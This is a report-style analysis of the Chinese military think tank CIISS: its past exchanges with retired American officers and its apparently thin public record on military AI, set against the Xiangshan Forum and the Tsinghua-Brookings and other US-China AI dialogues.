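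The harshest criticism came in a draft section of the US-China Commission's 2011 report. The commission cut the section before publication, but the Washington Free Beacon obtained a copy and reported on it in *Chinese Communists Influence U.S. Policy Through Ex-Military Officials*. The draft said that people and institutions affiliated with PLA intelligence played a prominent role in the Sanya exchanges, and named Xiong and CIISS. It argued that Beijing meant the exchanges to carry its preferred messages to American policymakers, and that Owens and others had repeated those messages in speeches and articles. It also said that retired general Ronald Fogleman had proposed to US officials that they delay the Pentagon report, without success.

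Owens replied that senior officials knew of and supported the project, and that he consulted the US embassy closely. He confirmed that the Chinese had raised the Pentagon report at the first meeting, but denied ever lobbying to change it, alone or with the initiative. His denial is hard to reconcile with the draft's account unless Fogleman acted by himself. The similarity between American speeches and Chinese talking points is weaker evidence, since a retired admiral with business in China may have held those views already. Richard Bush of Brookings was milder than most critics. He saw nothing wrong with retired generals meeting, as long as the Americans educated their counterparts and didn't just absorb the Chinese message.

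### Other partners

CIISS's peacekeeping work has a more concrete record. In 2004, CIISS and the defence ministry's peacekeeping office hosted China's first high-level peacekeeping seminar in Beijing, as part of the Challenges Forum network. It covered cooperation and coordination among UN member states. In 2014, China hosted the network's annual forum at the ministry's peacekeeping centre, with a visit to a police peacekeeping academy. The network doesn't say what CIISS did for that event. China also translates the network's reports into Chinese so that its peacekeepers can read them.

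CIISS has also sent people abroad. Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) hosted a CIISS delegation for two days of talks on the Middle East after the 2006 Lebanon war, security in the Asia-Pacific and "the Iranian threat". The notice of the visit is undated and doesn't name the delegates or report what they said.

Xiong's speeches better show what foreign audiences heard from the institute's leadership. In May 2008, a few months after the first Sanya meeting, he gave one on China's security policy, which the British defence institute RUSI summarised in *General Xiong Guangkai's Address*. He said that military force should not be the only answer to terrorism, and spent much of his time on energy, climate change and bird flu. He also pointed out that China had more troops in UN peacekeeping than the other four permanent members of the Security Council. RUSI's summary does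 not record him mentioning Taiwan.

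## What is public about CIISS's work on AI and military security?

CIISS has almost no public record of its own on AI. It co-hosts the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, which has held discussions of military AI, but web searches for the institute's name and military AI turn up no article or speech on the subject by anyone at CIISS. The institute is not listed among the participants in the best-documented AI dialogue between China and the United States. Other dialogues name few or none of the Chinese experts who attend, so CIISS could have taken part without being named.

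### Military AI at the Xiangshan Forum

AI was on the programme of the 10th forum in October 2023 and again at the 13th in September 2026. One speaker due to take part in 2023 came from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and helps victims of conflicts. *A humanitarian perspective on military AI*, an ICRC article this speaker wrote shortly before the event, shows what the ICRC planned to argue but does not record what anyone said there.

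The speaker's most urgent concern was autonomous weapons, which "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The ICRC wanted states to ban those that target people directly and those that behave unpredictably, such as weapons that run on machine learning, and to place specific restrictions on the rest. The speaker was also worried by the suggestion that AI could direct decisions on using nuclear weapons. Earlier that month, the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president had jointly urged states to finish negotiating new rules by 2026.

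The ICRC saw parallels with China's position, which would prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. How close the two positions are depends on how each side defines those terms, since two governments could accept this scheme and still disagree about nearly every weapon. The article does not compare which weapons each side would prohibit.

In 2026 the AI session, titled "Strengthening International AI Safety Governance", took place on the experts' day. According to Feng and Shen, the moderator was Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who directs an institute for defence technology and strategy at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. His title does not link him to CIISS.

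Vladimir Norov, a former secretary-general of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional security bloc, supported China's proposal for a world AI cooperation organisation at the session. He said that AI needed an institution for human oversight. Obaid Al Ketbi, a former general from the United Arab Emirates, wanted governments to draw clear red lines for AI in military operations, though his published remarks don't specify where. He also called for security audits of multinational AI companies that work in conflict areas, and for transparency about who had developed a technology, who was using it and for what purpose. David Santoro, who heads the Pacific Forum, an American research institute, told the reporters that AI arms control was not yet possible and that dialogue was the best available option.

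The ICRC described the 2023 discussion as about "security" governance, while the 2026 title uses "safety". This may only be a difference in translation, because the Chinese phrase 人工智能安全 covers both AI safety and AI security, as the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI explains in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). A session listed under "AI safety" on a Xiangshan programme may therefore not be about keeping advanced AI systems under human control.

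CIISS's only visible connection with these discussions is that it co-hosts the forum. It is just as unclear whether CIISS took part in a meeting in the summer of 2026. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), visited Beijing from 30 June to 3 July and met "the organizers of the Beijing Xiangshan Forum", according to UNIDIR (2026). They very probably discussed AI, because Geiss was promoting his institute's new centre on AI, peace and security in his talks with Chinese officials that week. But UNIDIR does not name the organisers, who could have come from CIISS, from its co-host CAMS or from both. UNIDIR gives much more detail about Tsinghua University, with which it signed a partnership agreement on the same trip.

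### What CIISS publishes

CIISS's quarterly, *International Strategic Studies*, is the obvious place to look for its views on AI. The library of the Bangladesh Institute of International and Strategic Studies catalogues some of the journal's articles. The title closest to AI is on military technology cooperation between the United States and India, and is among the 2024 articles, which also include one on Ukraine's foreign policy (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024). The 2023 articles, all from one issue, cover the order in the Asia-Pacific since the Cold War, Japan's new defence strategy and US policy towards Taiwan (Zhai, Qin and colleagues, 2023). Those from the last issue of 2025 cover the two-state solution for Israel and Palestine and the security dialogue between the United States, Japan, India and Australia (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

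These titles suggest that the journal covers regional politics and other countries' defence policies, but they are a small sample. The three catalogued articles from 2023 fill 36 pages of an issue that ran to at least 145. The library could easily have left out an article on AI.

Other parts of the PLA have written a good deal about AI. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a study for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes a growing debate over "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争), the PLA's term for warfare shaped by AI and autonomous systems. Participants in the debate expect AI to share in command, with machines and officers making decisions together and compensating for each other's weaknesses. They contrast this with "informatized warfare", in which armed forces fight through computer networks and shared data but people still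 make the decisions. They believe that whether the change amounts to a revolution depends on how far AI develops.

Xiong Guangkai, the institute's former chairman, is the one CIISS figure whose books might look like evidence of work on AI. His *International Strategy and Revolution in Military Affairs*, published in October 2003, belongs to an earlier debate about information technology. The "revolution in military affairs" was a popular idea in the 1990s that computers, sensors and precision weapons were changing how wars are fought. According to the foreword to Xiong's *International Relations and National Security*, the 2003 book and a 2006 sequel cover his work from 1997 to 2005. That was well before the PLA's current interest in AI. Tsinghua University Press published both books, which could also lead a hurried reader to connect Xiong with Tsinghua's AI project.

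### Who takes part in the AI dialogues

Tsinghua CISS, a university centre whose abbreviation is easily confused with CIISS, started its dialogue on military AI with the Brookings Institution in October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Each side has also published reports on the project and three reports on AI terminology, which shows how much such a dialogue can make public.

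The Chinese and American sides spent years working on terminology. *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), by Tsinghua's centre, CISS, reports that CISS experts had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and that the two sides had reached a joint interpretation of 25 of them. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed the first six, including "autonomous weapons systems", "lethality" and "human-machine interaction". The Tsinghua group's own glossary, CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), begins by defining "weapon".

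The dialogue also has a working group on scenarios. Its members simulate typical military uses of AI in order to draft rules for AI weapons, identify risks and plan how to control a crisis. At the 13th round, in Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 members discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and what each country means by "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's notice of the meeting (2025).

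Some participants have made detailed proposals. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the centre, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control unrealistic. He proposes that the two countries break nuclear systems down into individual steps and look for the risks in each. He wants other nuclear powers to accept the principle that humans must control nuclear weapons, and suggests that Track II talks could begin to define which other strategic weapons the principle should cover. He does not think the two governments should rush into substantive military talks.

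The Tsinghua centre's 2024 report names 17 people on the Chinese team. Two are retired senior colonels who used to work at the PLA's National Defense University, and none of the 17 has a CIISS affiliation. However, the list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified", so CIISS may still have taken part. Tsinghua CISS took seven people to meetings on AI in Geneva in 2026, none of them from CIISS. CISS (2026) names the National Defense University, but not CIISS, among the institutions that took part in a forum on AI and security that January.

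Less is public about other dialogues. The Tsinghua centre also held four rounds of talks with European experts in 2024 and 2025, together with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) describes the scenarios, including one in which a military AI system that advises commanders misidentifies a civilian ship and sets off an incident at sea. It recommends inviting defence officials as observers but lists no participants. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue separately brought Chinese, American and other experts together for two years to draft a code of conduct for military AI, but its notice of the result doesn't name the experts.

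Another series of talks between Americans and Chinese held a session in Thailand in May 2024. Its American participants included Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and a former senior official who asked for anonymity. Both described the series in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. The talks began covering AI around 2018. The group worked on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, and then on standards for testing military AI. The code sounds like the one from Geneva, and the two projects may be the same, but neither account connects them.

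The former official said that the Chinese had preferred to discuss broad principles until a role-playing exercise changed their minds. In the exercise, a weapon from one imaginary country killed a pilot from another because of a fault in its algorithm. The participants realised that nobody would believe the death was an accident unless the country that owned the weapon could show that it had tested seriously and been open beforehand. They then began drafting standards for investigating such incidents, so that each country could trust the other to find the cause and keep a faulty weapon out of service until it was fixed.

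The article does not name any Chinese participant or institution. The former official assumed that every meeting included "somebody whose job it is to collect information on us", and did not mind, because the Americans wanted their views to reach Beijing. An institute with CIISS's connections would suit that role, but so would several others, so the remark is not evidence that CIISS attended.

Concordia AI has compiled a database of unofficial and semi-official AI dialogues between China and the West. Its 2024 report counts eight since 2022 and says that most participants were foreign policy and military experts. The report's summary of the database does not mention CIISS, though one would expect the institute to take part in dialogues of this kind. The summary describes only one of the eight in any detail, a series between leading AI scientists.

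### The official talks

Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start official talks on AI. The two countries had tried such talks once before, in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass, who takes part in the Tsinghua dialogue for Brookings, called that meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) because the two delegations arrived with different ideas of the agenda. Later in 2024, Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding the two countries have reached on AI.

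No PLA body has a publicly stated part in the new talks. An analysis by the Asia Society, an American organisation, includes the PLA among the Chinese institutions with a stake in advanced AI, but describes it as working through a separate channel. The Central Military Commission's science and technology arm has teams that watch for commercial breakthroughs and connect them to military users. Through these teams, the PLA can pass its own assessments of AI up to the leadership. The analysis does not mention CIISS.

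Civilians also ran the Chinese side in 2024. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led it, with support from four civilian bodies for science, planning, the internet and industry, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. A Foreign Ministry arms control official headed the Chinese delegation even at an international summit on military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

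The new talks had not begun by early September 2026, when the Tsinghua centre republished an article in which its deputy director, Xiao Qian, discussed what they should cover. But a semi-official dialogue with AI on its agenda met in Beijing on 25 August. Chinese think tanks attended, though MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) doesn't identify them.

### Why the record is so thin

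Secrecy may explain part of the gap, given the institute's intelligence ties. The Americans who went to Thailand asked DefenseScoop not to publish until the meeting was over, to "protect the process", and some of the Tsinghua team chose to stay anonymous. Someone from CIISS could have sat in on either dialogue without it becoming public. Any AI research the institute does for the Intelligence Bureau would presumably be kept secret too.

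But the Chinese military does not keep AI out of public view. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) drew on official, military and academic sources and found an active domestic debate. Confidentiality also more often covers what participants said than the fact that they met. A regular AI dialogue at CIISS would need a foreign partner, and foreign partners often publicise such work. The Stimson Center, for example, published a summary of its 2023 visit to CIISS within about two months.

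A division of labour among Chinese institutions fits more of the evidence. The Foreign Ministry leads the official talks, Tsinghua CISS runs the best-known unofficial ones, and serving or retired officers from the PLA's universities provide military expertise. CIISS's main asset is its contacts with foreign armed forces, which are more useful for bringing people to a large conference than for agreeing on definitions of terms such as "lethality". Nobody has published a document that assigns these roles, though, and the pattern may be partly an accident. Tsinghua CISS began its dialogue in 2019, and foreign organisations may have kept working with people they already knew. The Asia Society also says that many institutions claim a role in Chinese AI policy and that it is unclear who is in charge, which makes a deliberate allocation of roles less likely.

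CIISS may do very little work on AI, as the journal titles suggest, and so have little to publish. But it also publicises little of its other work. Most of what outsiders know about its meetings comes from its foreign guests, who are often vague about whom they met. If CIISS had held a few private discussions of military AI, they might well have left no public sign. A programme on the scale of the Tsinghua dialogue would be much harder to miss, so CIISS is unlikely to have one.
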